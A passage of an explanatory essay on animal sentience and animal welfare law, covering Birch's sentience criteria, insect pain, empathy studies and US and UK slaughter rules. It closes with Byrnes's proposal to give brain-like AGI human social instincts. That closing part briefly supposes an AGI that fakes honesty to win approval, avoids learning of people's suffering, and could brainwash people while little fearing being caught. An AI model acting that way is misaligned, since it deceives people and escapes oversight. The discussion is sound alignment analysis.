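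The test may not be very demanding, since no group has clearly failed it. The reviewers answered that they had assessed only animals that already seemed likely to be sentient, and that jellyfish might well have failed. That is plausible, but they did not assess jellyfish in the same detail. *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* acknowledges that scientists still disagree about the groups the reviewers did assess.

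### Birch's precautionary argument

Birch responds to such doubts mainly with a precautionary argument, like the one Sneddon and colleagues make about fish. He argues that when the risks to welfare are severe, it is sometimes right to act on incomplete evidence. According to the 2021 review, British officials reasoned the same way in 1993. Their advisers told them that the evidence was insufficient to conclude that cephalopods suffer, but recommended giving the common octopus the benefit of the doubt.

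Birch developed the argument in his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience*. An animal is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if scientists know enough about the animal to design precautions. People who might harm a candidate must then consider which precautions would be proportionate, and Birch would ask panels of ordinary citizens to decide this. He argues that treating a sentient being as if it feels nothing tends to do it terrible harm, while the harm from unnecessary precautions is usually smaller and easier to control. His opening example is Kate Bainbridge, a hospital patient who went through months of agonising procedures without sedation because her doctors wrongly assumed that she was unconscious.

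*Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) questions whether caution supports only one policy. If fish might feel pain, someone worried about fish will want to restrict fishing, while someone worried about the freedom and livelihoods of fishers will want better evidence first. Both are being cautious, and the precautionary principle does not settle which risk matters more. Birch can answer that the precautions must be proportionate, but this leaves much of the decision to his panels. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that such panels would act boldly against established human interests.

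Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also criticise the evidence. They say Birch puts the most weight on behaviour in which an animal represents risks and rewards and compares their value, citing the hermit crab experiments as an example. They reply that a chess program can weigh the loss of a bishop against a stronger position without being conscious. People also make constant adjustments to stay upright, mostly without being aware of it. Crabs may still feel something, but weighing risks and rewards is weaker evidence of feeling than it first appears.

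In their most striking objection, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suppose that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and that our moral concern should be proportional to that capacity. There are roughly ten quintillion insects, so their combined interests would outweigh humanity's more than a thousand times over. The two don't say whether we should accept this conclusion or treat it as a reason to reject one of the assumptions. Birch draws much more modest conclusions, and his duty to avoid causing needless suffering does not require adding up interests in this way.

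### The test applied to insects

After Parliament left insects out of the UK 2022 Act, a group of scientists including Birch and the bee researcher Lars Chittka decided to apply the same test to them, according to The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering*. They drew on more than 300 studies to assess six orders, or major groups, of insects (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023, *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*).

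Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Can insects feel pain?* that adult flies and mosquitoes met six criteria, as did adult cockroaches and termites. Meeting six counts as strong evidence under the rule, and true crabs met five. Adult bees, butterflies and crickets met three or four, about as many as lobsters and squid, and beetles met fewer. They found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion.

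Much of the older scepticism about insect pain goes back to a 1984 review, which claimed that insects have no nociceptors. Researchers have since found several kinds, according to Faunalytics' *It's Time To Stop Assuming That Insects Don't Feel Pain*, but they have also found that insects lack the opioid receptors the review said they had. Lacking these receptors would have counted against insects under the 1991 list, but it need not under Birch's test, because other chemicals can play the same part.

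Other scientists think that researchers know too little about insect nervous systems to infer pain from behaviour, and that these systems are simple compared with those of mammals. Faunalytics' *Insects, Pain, And Robotics* summarises one such paper. The simplicity of insect brains is a reasonable ground for caution, but it doesn't explain why crabs should be treated differently. The 2021 review relied on insect nociceptors, and on the similarity between parts of insect and crustacean brains, in its case for crabs.

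Later experiments have filled some of the gaps. In 2024 a team including Gibbons and Chittka touched bumblebees on one antenna with a probe heated to 65°C, and for the next two minutes the bees groomed that antenna more than the other. This was evidence against scientists' frequent claim that insects do not tend their injuries. Targeted responses like this contributed to the crabs' grade, though the bees' grooming was brief compared with an octopus's care of a crushed arm.

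The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, published by a group of scientists and philosophers in April 2024, states that there is at least a realistic possibility of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, and that it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility when making decisions that affect them. Hundreds of researchers have signed it, which shows that many experts take insect sentience seriously, but it did not report new experiments. It is also not an independent check on Birch's approach, because he was one of the three people who launched it and its wording is close to his definition of a sentience candidate.

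In his book, Birch counts all adult insects as sentience candidates but leaves out penaeid shrimps, such as king prawns, which he thinks scientists should study further. The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 instead covers king prawns but not bees.

### Why are insects still outside the law?

The insect review came out only after the UK's 2022 Act had passed, which may explain why the Act leaves out insects. But ministers have had the power to add them ever since.

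Sajedeh Sarlak, who co-wrote the insect review, said that many decision-makers believe insects raise no ethical questions (New Atlas' *Study argues insects feel pain, raises questions around ethical farming*). In LSE's *The science of feeling* (2022), Birch warned against assuming that only the animals we empathise with can feel. The article's example was insect farms, which put insects through shredders but rarely attract the condemnation that battery chicken farms do.

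Protecting insects by law would also be difficult in practice. Birch agrees that a ban on treading on insects would be impossible to enforce, but he thinks lawmakers could write proportionate rules for insect farms. Even those rules would involve enormous numbers of animals. Gibbons, Crump and Chittka (2022), in *Insects may feel pain, says growing evidence*, estimate that people kill at least a trillion insects a year for food and animal feed, compared with about 79 billion farmed mammals and birds. Farmers use pesticides on many more. Gibbons and colleagues recommend pesticides that kill faster, and want the UK 1986 Act to cover experiments on insects.

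These difficulties are a better reason to keep insects out of the cruelty law than out of the UK 2022 Act. Adding insects to the Act would only let the committee comment on matters such as pesticide policy, which would put little burden on ministers, though it might embarrass them.

Insects have some legal protection in England. According to the 2021 review, a 2006 order forbids causing unnecessary suffering to any cold-blooded invertebrate in transport. The regulations on killing that campaigners have used on behalf of lobsters also cover other invertebrates. Whether those regulations restrict insect farms may depend on whether a court accepts that a fly can suffer.

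## How well does likeness to humans predict which animals are protected?

Birch's warning about insects was that people may protect only the animals they empathise with. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) had already measured how that empathy varies across species. In *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, they showed people photographs of 52 species and compared their reactions with how long ago each species last shared an ancestor with humans. If lawmakers followed these feelings, the law should protect our close relatives more than our distant ones.

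### Fifty-two species in pairs

The researchers used 47 animal species, including humans, along with four plants and a fungus. They used four photographs of each species and showed only adults, because young mammals attract extra sympathy. They left out domestic animals, which people may have bred for their appeal, and replaced some famous species with less famous relatives, using the beluga whale instead of the bottlenose dolphin, for example.

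The test ran online in late 2018. Each participant saw 22 pairs of photographs without names, and the two species in each pair came from different branches of the tree of life. Participants were randomly assigned one of two questions. The empathy question was which organism's feelings or emotions they felt better able to understand, and the compassion question was which they would save first if both were in danger of death. A species' score is the proportion of its pairings in which people picked it.

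The researchers analysed answers from 2,347 of the roughly 3,500 participants. They excluded minors, people without a European nationality, and anyone who contradicted themselves more than once when the program repeated some of the pairs.

| | Empathy question | Compassion question |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 1,134 | 1,213 |
| Highest and lowest scores | 0.91 and 0.12 | 0.79 and 0.08 |
| Divergence time at which scores stop falling | 611 million years | 565 million years |
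| Range of uncertainty | 518 to 703 million years | 413 to 797 million years |

Both scores fell as divergence time rose, then levelled off at around 600 million years. The researchers suggest that people can find almost nothing to recognise in organisms without a head or a front and back, such as jellyfish, mushrooms and plants. The two scores were also closely correlated (0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation), which means people mostly wanted to save the organisms they thought they understood.

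The tick and the oak were the clearest exceptions. People claimed to understand a tick about as well as they understood its relatives, but they were much less willing to save it, which looks more like dislike than indifference. Fear of harm can't be the whole reason, because the great white shark's compassion score was high for an animal so distantly related to us. People were also more willing to save the oak than other plants. The researchers mention its size, long life and upright shape as possible reasons, and white sharks are large too.

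Many welfare laws protect only vertebrates, but the researchers found that people's reactions changed gradually. They found no sudden drop in sympathy between vertebrates and invertebrates, between land vertebrates and fish, or between animals and plants.

The study has several limits. Participants saw only photographs, so they were reacting to the animals' looks and not to movement or sound. They were Europeans who chose to take an online test, and about three in five were women. The researchers want to test people from non-Western societies, such as hunter-gatherers, before claiming that the pattern holds for everyone. Choices between two pictures also rank the species without showing how much anyone would give up for them.

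Relatedness was also a proxy for looks, since people can't see how long ago two species diverged. The researchers think that people respond to visible traits that seem human, and that close relatives usually have more of them. But relatedness and appearance don't always match. The coelacanth, a rare deep-water fish, is more closely related to humans than to trout, yet people see it as more like a trout.

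### Faces, voices and films

People also seem to sympathise more with closely related species when they watch them on film. *Harnessing Virtual Reality to Influence Attitudes Toward Beef Consumption* summarises a 2008 experiment by Westbury and Neumann, who showed people clips of humans and animals in distress. The more closely related the species was to humans, the more empathy viewers reported. Their frowning muscles and their skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, also reacted more strongly, and these reactions are harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire.

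*Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* (Ragusa, 2025) attributes the pattern to signals that people read easily, especially faces, eyes, voices and movements. Mammals have mobile faces and make sounds in a range familiar to us. Most fish and reptiles lack the muscles for facial expressions, and insects signal with antennae and scents. Infant features also matter: *The Complexity of the Human–Animal Bond* reports that people find the faces of puppies and kittens as attractive as those of babies, and that studies have linked cuteness to greater compassion.

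Ragusa's review contains no new data, but it lists useful exceptions. Octopuses attract more concern than their evolutionary distance from us would predict, because people see them solve problems and play. Rats, bats and hyenas attract less concern than other mammals, partly because of their reputation as dirty or dangerous. An animal's behaviour and reputation can therefore matter more than how closely it is related to us.

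Humans don't always get the highest empathy score. Miralles, Grandgeorge and Raymond (2022), in *Self-perceived empathic abilities of people with autism towards living beings*, gave the empathy test to 202 autistic adults and compared them with the earlier participants. The two groups ranked other species in much the same order, but humans scored only 0.53 among the autistic participants, against 0.87 in the comparison group. Orangutans scored 0.91 in the comparison group, slightly more than humans. The researchers suggest one possible reason is that people hide or fake their feelings more than other animals do, which makes them harder to read. The test measures how well people think they understand an animal, and some of them may be wrong.

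### Minds and meals

How much of a mind people see in an animal depends partly on whether they eat it. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* describes research in which people rated the moral status of cows lower after eating beef jerky, and reports that the more edible people consider an animal, the less of a mind they think it has. People may therefore see cows as less like themselves because they eat them. A link between perceived likeness and legal protection could then arise from how people use animals. Divergence time is a cruder measure of likeness, but eating an animal doesn't change it.

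People also seem to learn some of their preferences as they grow up. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* describes a study in which American children aged five to nine were as likely to save dogs and pigs as humans, while adults would save one human over 100 pigs. Researchers in Poland recently replicated the finding. Children can recognise a human face, so adults' preference for humans can't simply be a response to appearance.

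*The Complex Ways Humans Empathize With Other Animals* (Le Beau Lucchesi, 2022) reports a Penn State University experiment that may help explain why sympathy doesn't always lead to protection. Participants who had to choose between empathising with a human and with a koala preferred the human. When the researchers presented the two separately, people tended to avoid empathising with humans but not with koalas. Daryl Cameron, who led the study, thinks people put their own species first when they feel forced to choose. Welfare laws often present this kind of choice, because somebody has to pay for the larger cage or the slower slaughter line.

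Myers, Preston and Sanborn found in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives* that people see death as a relatively worse harm to humans and torture as a relatively worse harm to animals. Slaughter law is similar in that it lets people kill a pig but generally requires them to stun it first.

In *Understanding Animal Minds and Mirroring Their Emotions*, Piazza, Leach and colleagues (2026) surveyed 150 and then 301 people in the UK with a questionnaire that separates understanding an animal's feelings from sharing them. Understanding better predicted a person's moral circle, the set of beings whose welfare they care about for their own sake, while sharing animals' feelings was more closely associated with avoiding meat. *Beliefs about animal emotions are associated with self-reported consumer behaviors* investigates whether people who attribute emotions to animals avoid animal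 products. Both studies rely on self-reports, and neither measures what legislators do.

### Nine animals and six areas of law

The table lists nine animals by how closely they are related to humans, with their protection in research, farming and slaughter. The date for the chimpanzee comes from the first study by Miralles and colleagues, the trout's from Donovan, and the minimum for invertebrates from Birch and colleagues. The other dates are rounded from the usual estimates, which are based on fossils and DNA. A dash means people in these countries don't normally farm or slaughter the animal for food.

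| Animal | Divergence time (million years) | US research (the US Act) | UK research | US farming | UK farming | US slaughter | UK slaughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 7 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Mouse | About 90 | No, if purpose-bred | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Dog | About 95 | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Pig | About 95 | Yes, in medical research | Yes | Some states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
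| Chicken | About 320 | No, if purpose-bred | Yes | Some states | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trout | About 450 | No | Yes | No | Cruelty law only | No | General duty |
| Octopus | Over 500 | No | Yes | No | No | No | General duty |
| Lobster | Over 500 | No | No | No | No | No | General duty |
| Fly | Over 500 | No | No | No | No | No | General duty, on paper |

Relatedness to humans predicts the broad order fairly well. In five of the six columns, if an animal has a protection, every listed animal more closely related to us has it too. The exception is American research law, which covers dogs and pigs but not purpose-bred mice, although mice are more closely related to us.

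This result is weaker than it sounds, because legislators often protect whole branches of the evolutionary tree, such as the vertebrates. Any branch that includes humans contains animals more closely related to us than those outside it, whatever the legislators' reason for choosing it.

Relatedness also can't explain why people treat equally related animals differently. Although octopuses, lobsters and flies all share the same last common ancestor with us, British scientists need a licence for a painful experiment on an octopus but not on a lobster or a fly. People also treat dogs and pigs very differently, though they are equally distant from us. Relatedness can't explain differences between countries either. British slaughter law covers chickens, but American slaughter law does not.

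### A slope in sympathy and steps in the law

Sympathy declines gradually as animals become less like us, but legal protection often stops at a fixed line. In the 2022 study, Miralles and colleagues reported average empathy scores among autistic participants that fell in similar steps, from 0.74 for most mammals other than apes to 0.65 for birds, 0.57 for reptiles and 0.51 for amphibians. American slaughter law covers only mammals, the US Act extends only as far as birds, and the UK 2006 Act extends as far as fish.

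Laws need some cutoffs, because an inspector has to know whether a laboratory needs a licence. Legislators could turn a gradual decline in sympathy into a cutoff by ignoring animals below a certain level, so sympathy may still influence the law. But if one threshold explained everything, laws that serve the same public should have about the same cutoff, and they don't. The US Animal Welfare Act covers a parrot in a zoo, while a chicken in an American slaughterhouse has no equivalent protection.

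A British law on wild animals gives more support to the idea that likeness predicts protection. The Wild Mammals (Protection) Act 1996, described in the appendix to the Animal Sentience Committee's paper on definitions, makes it an offence to beat, burn, crush or drown any wild mammal with intent to cause unnecessary suffering. This covers wild rats but not wild birds, frogs or fish, although a different law protects certain wild animals from being killed or injured. British lawmakers already accepted that all vertebrates could suffer, or at least protected captive ones, so evidence of suffering doesn't easily explain why this offence covers only mammals. The Act also makes exceptions for lawful shooting, pest control and the use of traps.

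### Why American slaughter law leaves out chickens

The 1958 federal slaughter law applies to "cattle, calves, horses, mules, sheep, swine, and other livestock", according to govinfo's *Humane methods*. Workers must make these animals insensible to pain with a quick method such as a gunshot or electric shock before they shackle, hoist or cut them. The law also accepts religious slaughter. Campaigners and the Department of Agriculture have long disagreed about whether "other livestock" includes chickens.

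The evidence is mixed on whether Congress meant "livestock" to include poultry. *Levine v. Vilsack* (2009), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reviews the history. Some of the competing bills named poultry, but the one that passed did not. Another part of the same law mentioned "livestock growers" and the "poultry industry" separately, which suggests that Congress considered livestock and poultry distinct. But a department bulletin published that same month counted chickens and turkeys as livestock. In 1960 the department settled on regulations that excluded poultry.

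In 1978 Congress repealed the law's only means of enforcement, a ban on federal purchases of meat from inhumanely slaughtered animals. It moved enforcement into the meat inspection law, which covered cattle, sheep, pigs, goats, horses, mules and other equines. In 2005 it replaced that list with a phrase that lets the Secretary of Agriculture add other species of livestock.

In 1995, the Animal Legal Defense Fund asked the department to write humane slaughter standards for poultry. The department refused because no federal law specifically required them. It restated that position in *Treatment of Live Poultry Before Slaughter* (2005), a notice from its Food Safety and Inspection Service, which inspects slaughterhouses. By then the department had received nearly 13,000 emails supporting a change in the law.

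In the notice, the service told slaughterhouses to follow "good commercial practices", which it said meant treating birds humanely. The legal basis was food safety. Rough handling bruises birds, and inspectors must condemn the carcass of a bird that died before slaughter. Birds must also have stopped breathing before they enter the scalding tank, so that they don't drown. The service advised companies to minimise the birds' "excitement, discomfort, and accidental injury". It did not claim in the notice that chickens suffer less than pigs, and the department had made no such argument about mice.

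Consumers, poultry workers and welfare organisations sued in 2005, arguing that inhumane slaughter endangered workers and people who ate the meat. The trial judge found the word "livestock" ambiguous but ruled that Congress had clearly meant to leave poultry out. The Ninth Circuit threw out that ruling without deciding the question, holding that the plaintiffs had no standing because winning might not help them. Even if "livestock" included chickens, the Secretary would still have to choose to add poultry to the inspection law, write new rules and get slaughterhouses to obey them.

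*Still in the Jungle* (Friedrich, 2015) gives figures that show how much work those rules would involve. In 2013, about 300 federally inspected plants killed 8.9 billion birds, while about 800 plants killed 148 million mammals. The average poultry plant killed almost 30 million animals, about 160 times as many as the average mammal plant. Friedrich was an advocate for Farm Sanctuary, which campaigns for farm animals, but his figures come from the department's statistics. He also cites a *Washington Post* report, based on the department's records, that workers unintentionally boil nearly a million chickens and turkeys alive each year because fast-moving lines fail to kill them first.

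Likeness could explain the exclusion of chickens, since every animal named in the law is a mammal. It doesn't explain the absence of rabbits, which are more closely related to us than cattle or pigs are but appear in neither the 1960 definition nor the 1978 list. People readily find rabbits appealing, and slaughterhouses kill few of them, so neither a lack of appeal nor large numbers explains their exclusion. The simplest explanation is that Congress started from the main farm mammals of the time and nobody with enough influence asked it to add rabbits.

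### Weighing the explanations

How people use pigs best explains their legal protection, because the US Animal Welfare Act covers them only in the laboratory and the slaughter law only at the end of their lives. According to the National Agricultural Library, the livestock industry has its own guidelines for farms, and independent auditors check compliance only if companies volunteer. Scott-Reid (2026) reported in October, in *Trump’s ‘New Era of Animal Welfare’ Excludes Almost All Farm Animals*, that the administration's new agenda expands protections for some animals but leaves out almost all of the 10 billion land animals that Americans farm each year.

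How people use an animal seems to shape moral judgments as well as laws. *Large language models exhibit speciesist bias against animals* tested AI systems that learn from human writing, so its results are indirect evidence about people. The models called using animals for food morally wrong in 32 percent of cases, for laboratory testing in 50 percent and for fur in 54 percent. They most often judged treatment to be wrong for rabbits, which people eat, experiment on, wear and keep as pets.

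Cost to industry helps explain why farming has so few federal rules. California's Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018, and a similar Massachusetts law require enough room for pigs, calves and hens to turn around, lie down and stretch their limbs. The pork industry argues that such laws raise prices and hurt small farmers, according to The New Lede's *Senate Farm Bill draft leaves out industry-backed provision*. The industry fought Proposition 12 up to the Supreme Court, which upheld it. The House then passed a farm bill that would override these state laws. By mid-September 2026, a Senate committee had advanced a version without that provision, according to Vet Times' *Farm Bill advances without controversial act amid welfare row* (2026), though senators could still add it.

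Proposition 12 also suggests that sympathy has more effect when voters decide directly. Pigs are equally like us whoever decides, but the Californians who supported the measure, unlike members of Congress, didn't have to answer to the pork industry. They may also not have thought much about how it would affect pork prices.

Numbers and cost best explain why American law does so little to protect mice and chickens. European laboratories also use mostly mice, but their use is licensed and reported. British slaughterhouses kill far more chickens than pigs, yet Britain's detailed rules on stunning cover poultry too. Large numbers make protection expensive, but a legislature can still decide to pay for it. Britain also passed its licensing law in 1876, before laboratories bred mice on an industrial scale, so its scientists had no existing exemption to defend.

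Companionship explains why the law protects dogs, as the anger over stolen pets in 1966 showed. Horses are a better test because they are livestock that many Americans regard as companions, riding them and giving them names. They are about as distantly related to us as pigs and cattle, and no more capable of suffering than cattle. Yet Congress has effectively blocked horse slaughterhouses in the United States since 2007, according to the ASPCA (2026), an animal welfare charity that also wants to ban exports for slaughter. Tens of thousands of American horses still go abroad to be killed each year. A 1996 law on transporting animals, reproduced by govinfo, also makes an exception for horses, because it gives the department no authority over the routine transport of other livestock or of poultry.

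The trout shows why no single explanation is enough. Britain protected trout in laboratories long before the trout experiments, so evidence from those experiments can't explain that protection. Likeness to humans and the cost to fish farmers could each explain why trout have weaker protection on British farms.

Evidence of suffering is most useful for explaining why the UK 2022 Act covers the octopus and the lobster, and it explains almost nothing in the American columns. The octopus is also easier to sympathise with because its problem-solving looks intelligent to us, which may be why researchers and campaigners took an interest in it. The lobster lacks this advantage, so evidence probably mattered more in its case.

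Chimpanzees score high on every measure of likeness to humans, but it is hard to tell whether lawmakers protect them for that reason. Scientists also have strong evidence that chimpanzees suffer, and laboratories use so few that protecting them disrupts little research.

Almost every explanation predicts that flies would be unprotected. People dislike them, kill them in enormous numbers and share no recent ancestor with them. Only the evidence of sentience predicts the opposite, since adult flies met more of Birch's criteria than crabs did. Adding flies to the UK 2022 Act would cost so little that dislike or lack of interest is a more likely reason for leaving them out than expense.

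## What would decide whom a brain-like AGI cares about?

Human sympathies could one day shape how an AGI behaves. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the non-profit Astera Institute, proposes making AGI safe by giving it a version of the instincts behind those sympathies. He works on brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AGI that would learn and form its motives using algorithms like those of the human brain.

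Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns from experience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of how brain research might make AI safer, reports his rough estimate that this part makes up 96 percent of the brain. Genes lay down the circuits of the "steering subsystem", which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. This subsystem rewards eating when hungry and punishes injury with pain, and Byrnes thinks all human goals ultimately come from it.

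Engineers train some AI systems in a similar way, with a reward function, which is code that scores what the system does. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that someone has built a brain-like AGI that pursues its rewards with no concern for human welfare, and asks what its programmers should write in the reward function instead. He would start with the drives that make people compassionate and helpful, but edit them to leave out spite, bloodlust and the craving for status. He warns that the same drives might lead to different behaviour in a machine that had never had a human body or childhood.

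Animals are relevant to this plan because they are at the mercy of people, who already have human social instincts. If an AGI became much more powerful than people, people could be in a similar position.

### An objection from 2022

In a 2022 online discussion of Byrnes's research, a reader told him that people have plenty of empathy for other humans, less for apes, less again for other mammals, and almost none for microbes. If the instinct is to be nicer to others the more they resemble oneself, the reader argued, an AGI that had it would be nice to other AGIs. Engineers would have to redirect the instinct toward humans. The reader saw no evidence that this could work, since nobody is kind to microbes, which are very different from us and much weaker.

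Byrnes doubted that resemblance to oneself was part of the instinct. Dogs can be friendly to people and goats, which look, sound and smell different from dogs, and he did not think dogs really know what they themselves are. He suggested that people care about elephants because of their cute faces and the way they move.

He guessed that the brainstem applies simple tests to sensory input to pick out things that are probably people. By his account, researchers have found that the human brainstem's face detector mostly responds to three dark blobs of about the right size, arranged in an upside-down triangle. Engineers could instead train an ordinary image classifier, which is software that sorts pictures into categories, to respond to anything they liked. He thought it would be easy to build an AGI that found cockroaches adorable and kittens gross.

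The reader assumed that people compare others with themselves. Byrnes thought that people respond to a template that evolution shaped around their own species. Both views predict roughly the same behaviour in humans, because a person resembles the human template. We therefore can't decide which is right from surveys showing that sympathy declines with evolutionary distance.

The two views lead to different predictions about an AGI, which need not have a face or a body. If the reader was right, it would care most about other machines, whereas if Byrnes was right, it would care about whatever triggered the detectors its designers gave it.

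The dog example supports Byrnes but does not settle the question, because breeding and upbringing might have overridden a preference for other dogs. People have bred dogs for thousands of years to get on with humans, and dogs that guard goats usually grow up among them.

Detectors might determine who receives sympathy, but Byrnes did not answer the other part of the reader's objection, which was whether sympathy survives when the other party is much weaker. At the time, Byrnes worried instead that an AGI might need a great many slow conversations with real people before it developed adult social feelings, and that engineers might be unable to remove envy without damaging everything else.

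### From a face to a feeling

Byrnes has since developed the idea in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, last revised in May 2026. The main difficulty is that the steering subsystem has very little information about the world. When someone learns that a friend is in pain, the cortex holds that knowledge as an unlabeled pattern of activity. Genes can't contain a rule that refers to this pattern, because it forms during the person's life. Byrnes's model explains in five steps how the pattern could still trigger an inborn reaction.

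1. **Inborn detectors.** The brainstem checks sights and sounds for rough patterns. One detector makes people jump at a scuttling spider, and it can be wrong in both directions, since a centipede may set it off while an odd-looking spider that keeps still may not. Byrnes thinks nearly all animals have similar detectors for members of their own species, which biologists call conspecifics. In humans these respond to faces, ways of walking, voices and touch.
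2. **A shared signal.** All of these detectors trigger the same reaction. In an earlier version of the paper, Byrnes called it the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. In April 2026 he renamed it the "social attention reflex", because he sees it as fast and involuntary, like being startled.
3. **Learned predictors.** Other parts of the brain learn which thoughts tend to accompany an inborn reaction, and can then trigger the reaction themselves. This is why people get nervous when someone tells them that a spider is behind them. In the same way, thinking about an absent friend can set off the social reflex.
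4. **Reading a feeling.** One kind of predictor learns to recognise a person's own feelings, and it learns only while that person is paying attention to their own body. When the social reflex fires, this attention lapses for a fraction of a second, and the brain's concepts of feelings can respond to the other person instead. Suppose Zoe smiles, and the observer knows from experience that smiling goes with pleasure. The concept of pleasure becomes active and the predictor responds. Because the reflex has just fired, the steering subsystem treats the response as information about Zoe.
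5. **Reward.** The steering subsystem turns Zoe's apparent feeling into a reward or punishment for the observer.

The size of the reward depends on two further things: whether the observer regards Zoe as a friend or an enemy, and how important dealing with her feels, which shows up as a brief burst of physical arousal. In simplified form:

reward ≈ friendliness × importance × apparent pleasure

Friendliness is negative for enemies, and apparent pleasure is negative when the other person seems to be suffering. A friend's suffering therefore punishes the observer, who can relieve the punishment by helping, while an enemy's suffering rewards the observer. The suffering of someone who seems unimportant has little effect either way. The formula leaves out some of Byrnes's details, such as his view that very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

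In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls the effect of a friend's feelings on us "Sympathy Reward". The same circuit also produces what he calls "Approval Reward". The circuit fires strongly during eye contact and conversation, when the other person is usually thinking about us, so we come to want others to think well of us. He would include both rewards in an AGI but leave out the responses to enemies.

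### Which parts are established?

Byrnes says that he becomes less confident as the argument goes on.

| Part of the model | His confidence | Support and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Inborn detectors for one's own species | Very high | Nearly all animals have inborn ways of mating, fighting and raising young |
| Learned predictors | Very high | People react to a spider they have only heard about |
| Control of attention and learning | Fairly high | He doesn't know exactly which brain pathways do it |
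| Reading another's feelings | Fairly high, though the idea is newer | Nobody has located the social reflex in the brain |
| The circuit for compassion and spite | Speculative | He calls his version oversimplified at best |

These are one researcher's ratings of his own theory, not a consensus among neuroscientists. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is a preprint, meaning it was released before formal peer review, and Byrnes taught himself neuroscience largely to solve this problem. The early steps have some support from others. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk magazine, also describes a steering subsystem that makes people pay particular attention to faces and voices. But Byrnes isn't certain which part of the brainstem detects faces, and he criticises the methods of some published studies on the subject.

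Evidence from rats is consistent with the last step but doesn't establish it. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats freed trapped companions only when they felt friendly towards them, as the formula would predict. But he acknowledges a simpler explanation, which is that rats may squeak in a certain way when they are happy, and other rats may find the sound rewarding. If so, the rescuers wouldn't need to represent what the trapped rat felt.

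Researchers could test the model by finding the brain's face detector, tracing which groups of cells it sends signals to, and studying each group separately. Byrnes also hopes for complete wiring diagrams of brains and thinks scientists could produce one for a mouse within years.

Engineers could use Byrnes's design even if the brain works differently, provided their code worked. But his main reason for copying human instincts is that they sometimes make people kind. If human compassion comes from some other mechanism, human kindness is much weaker evidence that his design would be safe.

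### Too few and too many

In 2022, Byrnes wasn't worried that an AGI's sympathy would go to the wrong kind of being, because designers could choose the detectors. In his 2026 notes, though, the first of three possible failures he discusses is a wrong moral circle, and he divides the errors into false negatives and false positives.

A false negative is a failure to care about someone who matters. In the worst case, an AGI might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. A false positive is care for something that does not warrant it. Byrnes's example is an AGI that spends resources on the welfare of teddy bears instead of humans. He thinks humans make both errors, and he considers the attempt by Blake Lemoine, then an engineer at Google, to help the company's language model LaMDA a false positive.

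Byrnes uses two standards to judge errors in an AGI's sympathy. In the 2026 notes he compares it with what the designers hoped for, and in *Social drives 1* with the set of beings who actually matter morally. These standards could differ. For example, designers who wanted an AGI to ignore insects would regard its concern for bees as a malfunction, but they would be wrong if bees can suffer. Byrnes offers no opinion on whether insects are sentient.

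He now also thinks detectors settle only the clearest cases. They reliably lead people to sympathise with their families but not with bacteria. In between, individuals and cultures differ. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may begin to care about them after reading a blog post or finding that their friends have all started to care. People can also lose sympathy in this way.

*Social drives 1* lists five ways in which sympathy can fail to arise, or be much weaker than it should:

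- The observer isn't thinking about the other person.
- The observer notices the person without responding to them as a person, for instance by attending to a deformity instead of a face.
- The observer sees the person as an enemy.
- The person seems unimportant.
- The observer wrongly believes that the person is doing well.

Another person's suffering is unpleasant to someone who sympathises. Helping ends the unpleasantness, but so does looking away, or deciding that the sufferer is an enemy or is really fine. Sympathy therefore gives people a motive to avoid feeling it. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone ever attends to a suffering friend than that people look away. He suggests that they attend because they like to think of themselves as compassionate and because anxiety keeps their attention on the problem, and that love plays a part.

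The earlier finding that people rate cows' moral status lower after eating beef fits this account. An AGI with Sympathy Reward would have the same motive to look away, and a highly intelligent one might be better than people at finding excuses. Copying Sympathy Reward without the forces that counteract this motive could therefore produce an AGI that cares about people but avoids learning how they are doing.

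### What designers could choose

Byrnes still wants designers to choose the detectors. He is sure that software can already recognise human speech well enough, and thinks ordinary machine learning could cover the other cues. His gut feeling is that designers should tune an AGI to care about people and not animals. Such an AGI would treat animals well to the extent that people wanted it to, and he thinks people mostly want that when it is "costless".

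This could leave many animals badly off. Lawmakers have often excluded animals from protection when it would be expensive, and an AGI that cared about animals only on people's behalf might do the same. Byrnes might reply that a very capable AGI could make good treatment much cheaper, but that wouldn't help animals if nobody asked for it.

Designers could also decide whose approval an AGI wanted, by using video classifiers to pick out particular people. Byrnes points out that parents have no such control over whom their teenagers admire. But that control would give designers a great deal of power over whose opinions count. Byrnes also worries that an AGI that wanted one person's approval might learn to seem honest instead of being honest. He would prefer it to take pride in understanding things and explaining them truthfully.

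### Kindness to the powerless

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes returns to the question of power in a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist argues that people behave well partly because they might get caught, while an AGI far more capable than people would have little fear of this and, if it wanted admiration, could brainwash people into giving it.

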